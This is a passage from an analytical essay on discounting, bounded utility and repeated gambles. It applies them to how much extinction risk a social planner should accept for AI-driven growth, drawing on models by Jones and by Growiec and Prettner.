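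His choice of rate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Investments double every decade or so because the economy is growing exponentially, but Goetz argues that the speed of light rules out exponential growth in the long run. An economy that grows with the cube of time grows by 3/t a year, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and still falling. Returns on investment would presumably fall with the growth rate. Several readers of Goetz's post raised similar objections, and one wrote that this kind of discounting lasts only as long as opportunity costs keep growing.

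Goetz accepts that the future would matter if some loophole in physics allowed exponential expansion, an exception he credits to Carl Shulman. He treats this as a way out of the problem, but it also affects the calculation for anyone who thinks it possible. Even a tiny probability that value would grow faster than the discount rate forever would make the expected stake infinite.

### Why later welfare might count for less

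The stake is therefore small only if the rate of pure time preference is high, and many philosophers and economists think the right rate is zero. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. But he also worked through the mathematics of a constant rate, choosing one that halves the value of an enjoyment for each century it is delayed, or about 0.7% a year.

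The basic case for a discount rate of zero is impartiality. Curing a headache does the sufferer as much good in one year as in another. Greaves gives a further argument, which she credits to Tyler Cowen. Suppose a woman could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected, so the later life seems clearly the better outcome. Yet at a discount rate of 1% a year, a life lived a century later counts for only 37% as much, so it would have to be about 2.7 times as good before a discounter preferred it.

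Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap, so pure time preference discriminates against today's young people as well as the distant, unborn people we tend to picture as its victims. At 3% a year, the lifetime welfare of someone born 25 years after another person counts for a little less than half as much, even if their lives overlap by decades.

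Those who favor a positive rate do so for several different reasons, which support very different rates. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) divide work on public discount rates into two main approaches, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Nordhaus took the market approach. He argued that r is the real return on capital, which anyone can observe in the market, and cited figures of around 6%, far above Stern's 1.4%. He also accused the Stern Review of imposing its authors' ethical views on the rest of the world.

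Suppose Nordhaus is right that policy should follow the market, and that the market rate is 4%. With Stern's figures for growth and curvature, δ would have to be 2.7%. But Stern could also match the market by keeping δ at 0.1% and raising the curvature to 3. Greaves observes that this choice doesn't affect the evaluation of a climate project, because only r enters the calculation. In a bet on humanity's survival, however, the stake is 37 years of today's world if δ is 2.7% and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. Interest rates alone therefore cannot determine the stake.

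Experiments measure impatience more directly. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which adults discounted at an average of about 33% a year, far above the roughly 5% typical of macroeconomic models. If the full 33% were pure time preference, the stake would shrink to three years of today's world, which is small in absolute terms. But these experiments mostly test how people weigh benefits to themselves, which they know they may not live to receive. People's impatience about their own rewards gives governments little reason to discount the lives of others.

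A democratic version of the argument is that a government should act only on the preferences of its present citizens. The economist Stephen Marglin took this as an axiom, but Arthur Pigou, an earlier economist, thought that government was also a trustee for the unborn. Their disagreement is plainly ethical, although *Philosophy protects the climate* (Broome, 2025) says that some economists' reactions to the Stern Review showed they believed economics to be independent of ethics. Even on Marglin's view, the stake depends on how much citizens care about their descendants, which their bond purchases may not reveal.

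The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a more mathematical argument. If humanity might go on forever, an undiscounted sum of welfare may not converge, and there may be no way to say which of two infinite futures is better. Koopmans proposed some plausible conditions for ranking such futures and proved that only a ranking that favors earlier welfare satisfies them. One can reply that humanity will not last forever, or reject one of the conditions. The simplest reply, which Greaves takes from the economist Partha Dasgupta, is that any positive discount rate is enough, however small. A rate of 10^−100 percent a year satisfies the theorem and can make an infinite stake finite. But on its own, that rate would allow a stake of up to 10^102 years of today's world, so Koopmans's argument cannot show that the stake is small.

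Another worry is that a zero rate would require people now to save too much. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under fairly plausible assumptions, they would have to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations. In Ramsey's earlier illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. This seems especially unfair because the beneficiaries will probably be richer than the savers. But that is a reason to assume greater curvature, so that gains to richer people count for less. Greater curvature reduces the required saving while leaving ρ at zero and the stake at v/h.

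In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) shares the worry about demandingness but looks for a rate that does not treat lateness itself as a reason to discount. He would discount for the chance of any event, outside the model, after which the policy under consideration would make no further difference. Extinction is the usual example, and he wants to include others. Including them could raise the rate noticeably for an ordinary policy, but not by much for a bet that risks ruin. Ruin leaves no value at all, so losing the bet would be irrelevant only after an event that would have ended everything anyway. His rate for such a bet is therefore just the background risk of those events.

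The best argument for a substantial rate may come from personal ties. Most people think it is acceptable to put their own children before strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise put itself and its children before people in the distant future. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complained that Stern had ignored this view, which goes back to David Hume and probably matches public attitudes around the world. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that moral philosophers agree on a zero rate partly because they have neglected reasons based on personal ties.

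Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that a future person's welfare can be just as valuable as ours even if we have no duty to maximize total welfare. On their view, the permission to favor one's family belongs in an account of what people owe each other, not in a discount rate. Parfit also objected that personal ties give no reason to discount grave harms. A parent may buy toys for their own child instead of a stranger's, but may not put the stranger's child in mortal danger to do it. A bet that risks extinction endangers everyone's children for a prize, so it looks more like endangering the stranger's child than like buying the toys.

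Concern based on personal ties also doesn't decline at a constant rate. People may care more about their grandchildren than about people in the year 3000, but hardly anyone cares more about the hundredth generation from now than about the 101st. Suppose concern fades over the first century and then settles at a tenth of its original strength. With a background risk of 0.01% a year, the stake would fall from 10,000 years of today's world to a little over 1,000. A constant discount rate of 3% would reduce it to 33 years.

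### Rates that fall over time

A rate that starts high and falls later would fit this kind of concern better, and Martin Weitzman gave a separate argument for one. He proposed averaging the discount factors (the weights that the possible rates give to a particular year) instead of the rates when the right rate is uncertain. At 0.1%, a year two centuries away still has 82% of its weight, and at 3% it has 0.2%. The higher rate soon contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate declines toward the lowest possible one. A small chance of low background risk can dominate the stake for the same mathematical reason.

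If we are equally confident in pure rates of 0.1% and 3%, the stake is the average of 1,000 and 33 years, or about 517 years. Averaging the rates first would give 1.55% and a stake of only 65 years.

Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out a puzzle in Weitzman's method. Weitzman measured a project's worth in present value, but if it is measured in value at a future date, the effective rate rises toward the highest possible one. Greaves reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, but not on why. Most of that later work concerns uncertainty about facts, such as future growth. Uncertainty about pure time preference is moral, and there the puzzle seems harder to dismiss. The figure of 517 assumes that a year of today's world is worth the same on both moral views, but the mathematics doesn't determine which year's value to hold equal. If a year two centuries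 from now is worth the same on both views instead, a year of today's world is worth about 400 times as much as that year on the 3% view and only 1.2 times as much on the 0.1% view. The 3% view would then dominate any average of the two.

Governments have adopted declining rates anyway. According to Greaves, Britain's official guidance in 2003 recommended 2% for effects between 126 and 200 years away and 1% beyond that. These rates apply to consumption, so they can't be used directly to calculate the stake, but a similar schedule for welfare would leave a large one. For example, a pure rate of 3% for the first 30 years and 0.1% after that gives a stake of about 426 years of today's world, a little under half of what a rate of 0.1% throughout would give.

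The drawback of a declining rate, as Ramsey saw in 1928, is that people who use one will not stick to their plans. If the rate is higher for the first fifty years, people living in 1928 will compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people living in 2000 will compare them at the higher one. If each generation discounts from its own present in the same way, only a constant rate avoids this conflict.

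The conflict affects bets too. Suppose that, under the schedule just described, someone in 30 years will be able to bet on doubling the 20 years that follow. Seen from today, all of those years fall in the patient part of the schedule, and the break-even risk is 1.9%. The people who face the choice will start the schedule afresh, with 30 impatient years ahead of them, and will accept a risk of up to 3.4%. If the risk is 2.5%, people today would want to forbid a bet that they would take if it were offered to them now. They can foresee that their successors will want to take it, so they have a reason to bind them, and their successors will have the same reason to bind the people who come after them.

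### When danger makes people impatient

Pure time preference and background risk have so far been treated separately, and the arguments against pure time preference don't apply to background risk. In Growiec and Prettner's model, extinction risk is itself the reason for impatience. Each person faces a constant yearly risk of dying, m, and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, h. A completely selfish person has no reason to care which of the two ends their life, so each year's welfare counts for (1 − h)(1 − m) times as much as the previous year's. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts less. If births keep the family at a constant size, they offset individual deaths but do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so the factor is 1 − h.

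Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe that extinction is more likely should become more impatient, which will make them less willing to pay for projects with distant benefits, including projects that would prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner think this may help explain why humanity spends so little on reducing catastrophic risks.

Greater danger weakens the case for some kinds of prevention but not others. A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a stake of 1,000 years, while a yearly risk of 0.2% gives 500. Lowering this year's risk by 0.01 percentage points is therefore worth 0.1 years of today's world in the first case and 0.05 in the second, consistent with the paradox. But a more dangerous world also has more risk to remove, so eliminating a tenth of this year's risk is worth 0.1 years in both cases. Permanently lowering the risk to 0.01% a year is worth 9,000 years in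 the safer world and 9,500 in the more dangerous one. Growiec and Prettner allow for this as the only exception to their rule, since people who believe that a measure will lower the risk can both approve it and become more patient. The exception is large because most advocates of prevention hope for a lasting reduction in risk.

The paradox applies more strongly to gambling than to prevention. A player who learns that the background risk is 0.2% rather than 0.1% should accept about twice the chance of ruin for one good year. If many players take such bets year after year, each player's bets add to the background risk the others face. Every player then has a smaller future to lose, so a bet that would be too dangerous for a lone player can start to look acceptable.

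## Limits on what more wealth is worth

Even a player who counts every future year in full can doubt that much greater wealth would make those years much better. The economist Charles Jones models this doubt in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his main example, successful artificial intelligence permanently raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but switching it on carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. For a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, the highest acceptable risk ranges from 35% down to 1.9%, depending mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

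### Where the limit comes from

Jones uses a standard formula for the utility that a person gets from a year of consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

or ū + log c when the curvature, γ, is exactly 1. Average consumption in the United States today counts as c = 1, and ū is a constant.

At a γ of 2, the second term is −1/c. Doubling consumption from today's level then adds 1/2 to utility, the next doubling adds 1/4, and the one after that adds 1/8. All the doublings together, however many there are, add no more than 1. The same thing happens at any γ above 1: the second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so utility approaches ū but never passes it. At a γ of 1, every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69, and there is no limit. (The limit applies to one person's utility in one year. The total value of the world can still grow with the number of people and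 years.)

The constant ū has to be large enough to make life better than death, whose utility Jones sets at zero. He calculates ū from the value of a statistical life, the money value of preventing one expected death, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of dying. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This makes today's utility 6 and ū equal to 6 + 1/(γ − 1), which is 7 at a γ of 2, 6.5 at a γ of 3, and 106 at a γ of 1.01.

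At a γ of 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the utility that unlimited wealth could provide. Someone who expected to stay at that level should accept up to a one-in-seven risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth, so a round of Russian roulette, at one in six, would be slightly too dangerous. At a γ of 3, the highest acceptable risk is one in 13. At a γ of 1.01, it is 94%, which hardly anyone would accept.

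### The stake and the prize

The planner adds up these yearly utilities over everyone who will live. Later years lose weight through pure time preference, but births and deaths also change the number of people who enjoy them. The effective discount rate is therefore

d = ρ + m − b,

where m is the yearly death rate and b is the birth rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so d is 2%. If utility never changed, the stake would be 50 years of today's world.

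The case of γ = 2 is easy to work out by hand. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and a person's utility t years from now is 7 − e^(−0.02t). Discounting at 2% gives

V0 = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325.

Now suppose AI delivers infinite consumption at once, an extreme form of what futurists call a singularity. Utility is then 7 in every year, so V1 is 350, and the break-even risk is 25/350, or 7.1%. Jones's general formula for a singularity gives the same answer:

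q* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/d).

Here v = 6 is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, and g = 2% is ordinary growth. The first factor, 1/7, is the share of the maximum utility that people still lack. The second, 1/2, accounts for the part of that gap that ordinary growth would close without the bet. If AI merely raises growth to 10%, the prize is 350 − 1/0.12, or about 342, and the break-even risk is 4.9%.

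Dividing these totals by 6 converts them into years of today's world:

| Curvature (γ) | Stake | Prize: 10% growth | Break-even risk | Prize: infinite consumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 58.3 | 89.7 | 35% | 883 | 93% |
| 2 | 54.2 | 56.9 | 4.9% | 58.3 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 1.9% | 54.2 | 2.6% |

Raising γ from 1.01 to 3 cuts the prize of infinite consumption from 883 years to 54, but reduces the stake by less than a tenth. The stake changes little because it consists almost entirely of being alive at something like today's standard of living, and the limit doesn't reduce the value of that. At a γ of 1 or below, infinite consumption has infinite utility, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for it, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

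A journal published Jones's working paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), he summarized its acceptable risk as 33% when γ is 1 and "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. The second figure is lower than the working paper's 4.9%, but in both the paper and the talk, the acceptable risk falls sharply as γ rises.

### Getting rich sooner

With ordinary growth of 2% a year, consumption doubles about every 35 years. After a century, utility at a γ of 2 would be about 6.9 out of a possible 7 without help from AI. Faster growth therefore mainly brings forward a level of welfare that people would have reached anyway, which makes it an "advancement" in Ord's sense. Even with no discounting, and however long humanity lasts, having infinite consumption now instead of growing toward it at 2% a year is worth only 8.3 years of today's world.

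When the planner discounts less, the future at stake is worth more, but extra wealth adds hardly anything more to its value. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, which reduces d to 0.55%. The break-even risk for a singularity then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a γ of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% at a γ of 3. It approaches zero as d does. If population is constant and the only reason to discount is a background risk of 0.1% a year, the formula gives a break-even risk of 0.68% at a γ of 2. With a background risk of 0.01% a year, it gives 0.07%.

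Without the limit, patience makes the bet more attractive instead. When γ is 1, each year of faster growth raises utility by the same amount in every later year, and a patient planner gives those later years more weight. The break-even risk for 10% growth rises from 36% to 75% as d falls from 2% to 0.1%. Two people who both care about the distant future can therefore accept very different risks if they disagree about γ.

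Ordinary growth also makes a large difference to a simpler model at the start of Jones's paper. In that model, society can run the AI for as long as it likes, and each year of use brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. After society switches it off, consumption stays constant forever. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life starts out worth 6 years of consumption and becomes worth more as people get richer.

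With a γ of 1, the value of a year of life does not reach the threshold of 10 times annual consumption until consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years of running the AI, with a total extinction risk of 33%. With a γ of 2, consumption only has to rise 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the threshold falls to 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

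But the alternative to AI in this model is an economy that never grows again, which makes the opportunity cost too low. Suppose instead that consumption grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. A year of AI then adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and it puts at risk a future that was going to get better. At a γ of 1, the condition for continuing becomes

6 + log c + 0.02/d < 8.

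If d is 2%, the planner should stop after 10 years instead of 40, when log c reaches 1. The total risk is then about 10% instead of 33%. If d is 1%, the planner should never start.

### Longer lives

Jones finds one important exception to this caution, when AI lengthens lives. An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. He supposes it halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the break-even risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% at a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at a γ of 3.

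The value of more wealth is limited because wealth only improves years that are already good. An extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, so the limit doesn't apply to it. In the formula, the lower death rate reduces the discount rate on the prize from 2% to 1.5% and doesn't change the stake. At a γ of 2, the prize becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, against a stake of 325. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lower death rate. If AI halved the death rate without raising growth, the break-even risk would still be about 26%.

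Lower discounting now makes the planner willing to accept more risk. With ρ − b at −0.45%, the discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. At a γ of 2, the stake is 206 years of today's world and the prize, with infinite consumption, is about 2,300. The break-even risk is 91% whether γ is 2 or 3. The cut in the death rate is still half a percentage point, but it removes ten-elevenths of a 0.55% discount rate, compared with a quarter of a 2% one.

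The 91% depends on the strange assumption that the birth rate stays the same when deaths fall, so annual population growth is half a percentage point higher forever. After 2,000 years, the population would be about 22,000 times as large as it would have been without AI. Jones anticipates this objection with another example, in which the same number of people are born each year but each lives 200 years instead of 100. The population doubles and then stays level, and a planner who does not discount should accept a risk of up to 50%. This shows that accepting a large risk doesn't require endless population growth, although the 91% figure still depends on it.

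In both examples, AI also makes the population larger. If people had fewer children, so that the population stayed on its old path, b and m would fall together and d would not change. The break-even risk for 10% growth would then return to 4.9%, as if doubling everyone's life span were worth nothing. The planner's sum adds up years of life regardless of who lives them, so one life of 200 years is no better than two consecutive lives of 100. Most people would probably disagree because they care especially about people who already exist, a concern the sum leaves out.

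### A much lower estimate

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious conclusions from a similar model. In their main case, AI takes over running the economy and raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. With a discount rate of 3% a year and a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. That limit is about 0.001% at a γ of 2 and 45% at a γ of 1. At a γ of 0.7, the growth is worth any risk short of certainty.

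They also consider later disasters, which could happen if an AI that starts with good goals cannot correct them when circumstances change. Their planner would accept an AI certain to cause extinction only if the end came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a γ of 1, 42 years would be enough. If AI brings a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction and a further risk of extinction after 50 years, the planner accepts a later risk of up to 1.2%. That is more than four times the limit for immediate extinction, because the years after the 50th, discounted at 3% a year, account for only about 22% of the future's value. If the yearly danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never accept the AI at a γ of 1.5.

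Jones's method gives a break-even risk of about 16%, far above 0.28%, when it uses the same growth rate, discount rate and γ but values a year of life at six years of consumption. The gap comes from where each model places today's population on the utility curve. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If average consumption is around $40,000 a year, the minimum is less than a dollar a year.

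At a γ of 1.5, this puts people today at 99.5% of the maximum utility and makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. At a γ of 2, a year of life would be worth nearly $2 billion. People's choices about risk don't suggest that they value life anywhere near this highly, so Growiec and Prettner's very low figures are poor evidence that wealth is worth so little. Their results at a γ of 1 are more credible, because a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption.

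They write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures show this when γ is 1, with the acceptable risk for 30% growth rising from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. But when γ is 1.5, that risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%, for the same reason as in Jones's model.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. At a γ of 1, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so for a planner who expects that growth, giving up seven-eighths of it is like getting rich seven years later. The same planner would accept a 45% risk if there were no way to reduce it, because the alternative of slow growth looks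 so bad in comparison.

### How far the curve can be trusted

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks and modest sums, such as the extra pay people want for a slightly more dangerous job. It measures how people trade money against safety near their present income. Beyond that range, the value of more consumption depends on γ, and nobody has observed how people weigh extinction against a 50-fold increase in consumption.

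Errors in the value of life matter less than errors in γ. With γ at 2, the break-even risk for a singularity is 7.1% if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, 12.5% if it is worth 3, and 3.8% if it is worth 12. With the value kept at 6, lowering γ to 1.5 raises the break-even risk to 17%, and lowering it to 1.01 raises it to 93%. Growiec and Prettner raise the more basic worry that γ in these models also describes how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and there is no obvious reason why that should determine how much extinction risk humanity ought to accept. They suggest using preferences that separate willingness to shift consumption from willingness to accept risk.

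The curve also implies very different acceptable risks for rich and poor people. At a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 14% for a singularity, and someone who consumes a quarter of it should accept up to 29%. At ten times the average, the limit is 0.7%. According to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (SIEPR, 2024), Jones's work suggests that poorer countries might be more willing to take the risk, because an extra thousand dollars is worth more to people who have little. Jones also suggested that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, though the same bet would cover everyone.

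The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is not. At a γ of 2, utility reaches zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and below that level life counts as worse than death in the formula. Billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living, so a curve fitted to American choices can't be right for them. Even where extra money would do a great deal of good, richer people could provide some of the gain expected from AI now without putting anyone's survival at risk, so that part of the gain isn't a reason to gamble.

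New kinds of goods are a more serious problem for the limit. The formula treats growth as more of the same consumption, but no amount of money could have bought an antibiotic in 1800. If inventions change what money can buy, they may raise the limit itself. Suppose AI delivers infinite consumption and also raises the limit by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7. At a γ of 2, with Jones's original discount rate, the break-even risk more than doubles, from 7.1% to 15.6%. If AI doubles the limit, the break-even risk is 54%. Ordinary research would presumably produce some of these goods too, and those belong in the stake. If ordinary research would have raised the limit by the same tenth after 50 years, the break-even risk falls from 15.6% to about 12%. Accepting a low break-even risk therefore requires confidence that AI won't make new kinds of good life possible, or that people would soon have found them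 without it.

Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. In his talk, Jones said, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. One reason to count it as worse is that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, as Growiec and Prettner point out in their paper on impatience.

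A 10% chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10% of people if the population would recover from those deaths. In Jones's model it never recovers, because the survivors' descendants remain 10% fewer forever, so the two losses are equal. Suppose instead that numbers return to normal after 50 years, the background risk is 0.1% a year and there is no pure time preference. The death of 10% of people is then equivalent to losing about five years of today's world, while a 10% chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 100. On those assumptions, a planner who accepted extinction risk in exchange for fewer cancer deaths, at the one-for-one rate that suits a selfish individual, would undervalue survival by a factor of about 20.

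## Limits on the value of the whole future, and repeated bets

Jones limits only how much wealth can add to each year of a person's life. A stronger view puts an upper limit, B, on the value of the whole future, however many people, planets or centuries it contains. No prize can then be worth more than B, and no bet can justify a risk of ruin above

1 − V0/B.

The ceiling is 1% if the future without the bet is worth 99% of B, 50% if it is worth half of B, and 99% if it is worth a hundredth of B. Believing in a limit therefore settles very little until we know how close the future without the bet comes to that limit.

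MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a "Common-sense utopia" as a reference point. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Their intuition is that no possible future is good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

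Many people will share that intuition, but it requires only that B be less than 1,000 times the value of the utopia. If B were 500 times that value, people living in the utopia could still be right to accept a 99% risk of ending it. Ruling out Cowen's 49% risk, whatever the prize, requires V0 to be at least 51% of B.

MacAskill and Assadi discuss limits because a low one might support Nick Bostrom's rule that people who care impartially about the future should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. If nearly every future in which humanity survives comes close to the limit, there is little left to improve except the chance of surviving. They reply that the limit would have to fall in a narrow range, low enough for most of those futures to approach it but high enough that the world isn't close to it already.

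With a limit in that range, V0/B is roughly the probability that humanity survives. Suppose humanity has a five-in-six chance of reaching a future worth 99% of B, and otherwise dies out soon. V0 is then 82.5% of B, and the highest acceptable risk is 17.5%. Only a prize that also removed the background danger could justify a risk that high. If the danger remained after a win, V1 could be at most five-sixths of B, and the highest acceptable risk would be 1%.

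### How long a limit lets the betting go on

Cowen also asked Bankman-Fried about playing double or nothing over and over. With no limit on value, each round at 51% multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds multiply it by 1.22. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.51^10, or 0.12% (one in 840), and all of the expected value comes from that case, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

Now suppose that value rises in proportion to the number of Earths until it reaches 100 times its starting level, and then stops. A player with 32 Earths should still flip again, because 51% of 64 is 32.64. After a sixth win the player has 64 Earths and stops, because the 128 Earths from a seventh win would be worth only 100, and 51% of 100 is less than 64. This strategy gives the player a 1.8% chance of surviving and raises expected value by 13%.

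Value might instead level off gradually. A simple curve of this kind gives n Earths a value of Bn/(n + B − 1), which is 1 for a single Earth and approaches B as n grows. The table compares the two shapes.

| Limit, as a multiple of the starting value | Flips if value is proportional up to the limit | Chance of surviving them | Flips if value levels off gradually | Chance of surviving them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
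| 1.9 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 13% | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 6 | 1.8% | 2 | 26% |
| 1 million | 19 | 1 in 360,000 | 15 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 10^22 | 73 | 1 in 2 × 10^21 | 68 | 1 in 8 × 10^19 |

The last limit is MacAskill and Assadi's rough count of the star systems humanity could reach. It would apply if each system could hold one Earth's worth of value and the number of systems were the only constraint on total value.

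A player with a distant limit would eventually stop betting, but usually loses everything first. The shape of the curve also matters. On the gradual curve, the player refuses even the first flip unless the limit is more than 50 times the starting value, because a slight bend in the curve is enough to cancel the bet's 2% margin. With a 60% chance of winning, the player would accept the first flip if the limit were more than five times the starting value.

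Rogero thought that a lucky player would soon reach a universe so good that nothing the Flipper offered would be worth risking it for. That may be true, but few players would be that lucky, since a fair coin gives seven wins in a row less than 1% of the time.

A limit on the future's value works much better when each round of betting carries little risk. In the blog post *St. Petersburg Demon*, a demon is about to create a universe with 10 happy people and offers the player a roll of three dice. If all three come up six, the demon creates nothing, and on any other roll he doubles the number of people. Then he makes the offer again. Each roll carries only a one-in-216 risk, yet a player who always accepts is certain to end up with nothing. According to the post, only someone with bounded utility can refuse at some point without being inconsistent. Making utility logarithmic in population doesn't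 help, because the demon can offer to double the utility instead.

Readers of the post disagreed over whether always rolling has an expected value of zero or no expected value. Either way, a player who puts no limit on value has no best place to stop, because one more roll always has a higher expected value than stopping. If value is instead proportional to population only up to a trillion people, the player rolls 37 times and has an 84% chance of reaching a trillion.

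### Reckless, timid or intransitive

The problem also affects people who don't maximize expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed holding a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

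Each swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless if, for any sure reward and any probability above zero, however tiny, some larger finite reward at that probability is better than the sure one.
- It is timid if there is some reward whose probability should not fall even slightly, whatever larger reward is on offer in exchange.
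- It is intransitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, we can start with any sure reward and repeatedly find a bigger one that more than makes up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of such steps brings the probability as low as we like. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last prospect above the first, so it is reckless.

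Someone who maximizes expected value is reckless if they put no upper limit on value and timid if they do. A reckless player will accept any risk of extinction short of certainty if the prize is large enough.

Timidity has strange results. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that no plan with a 9.9% chance of success is better, however many lives it might save. Now suppose the original plan is changed so that in 99 of every 100 cases where it works it saves 10,000 people, and in the remaining case it saves 999. That is surely an improvement. Each further change saves ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the rare one. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, this plan must be better than the original, which contradicts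 the theory. A believer in bounded value has to say that at some point, multiplying the usual number of survivors by ten isn't worth losing one life in a case 99 times less likely.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, proposes setting formal decision theory aside when it leads to results like these. People did without it for most of history, and ignoring it isn't necessarily irrational. But anyone who accepts the devil's first deal and refuses his last will struggle to explain what was wrong with the first one they refused.

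### The paradoxes of unlimited value

The main case for a limit is that recklessness has its own problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. But every possible result is finite, so the gamble is better than any result it can have. A player who wins any amount, even millions of units, should gladly give it back for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either allows a gamble of this kind or violates an even more basic principle, that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

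The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli avoided the original paradox, which was about money, by measuring the worth of money with a logarithm. In 1934, as *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) recounts, Karl Menger replied that the paradox returns if the payouts grow fast enough, and he concluded that utility must have a limit. According to *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), utility needs no limit if wealth itself is limited. The future could be limited too, since only so many stars are within reach. But even with a limit of 10^22 Earths, the player in the table still flips 73 times.

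Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, raises a problem for the view that rationality requires risk neutrality about welfare. If gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, natural extensions of the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded. Total welfare seems to have no upper limit, because there could always be more people with good lives. A rational agent's utility therefore can't keep rising in proportion to total welfare, though Bankman-Fried's view requires it to.

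Reckless agents also become obsessed with infinite value. If they would give up any finite future for a tiny chance of a big enough finite reward, they would surely do so for the same chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a finite utopia, but if they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value, and they would keep looking unless they became completely certain of failure.

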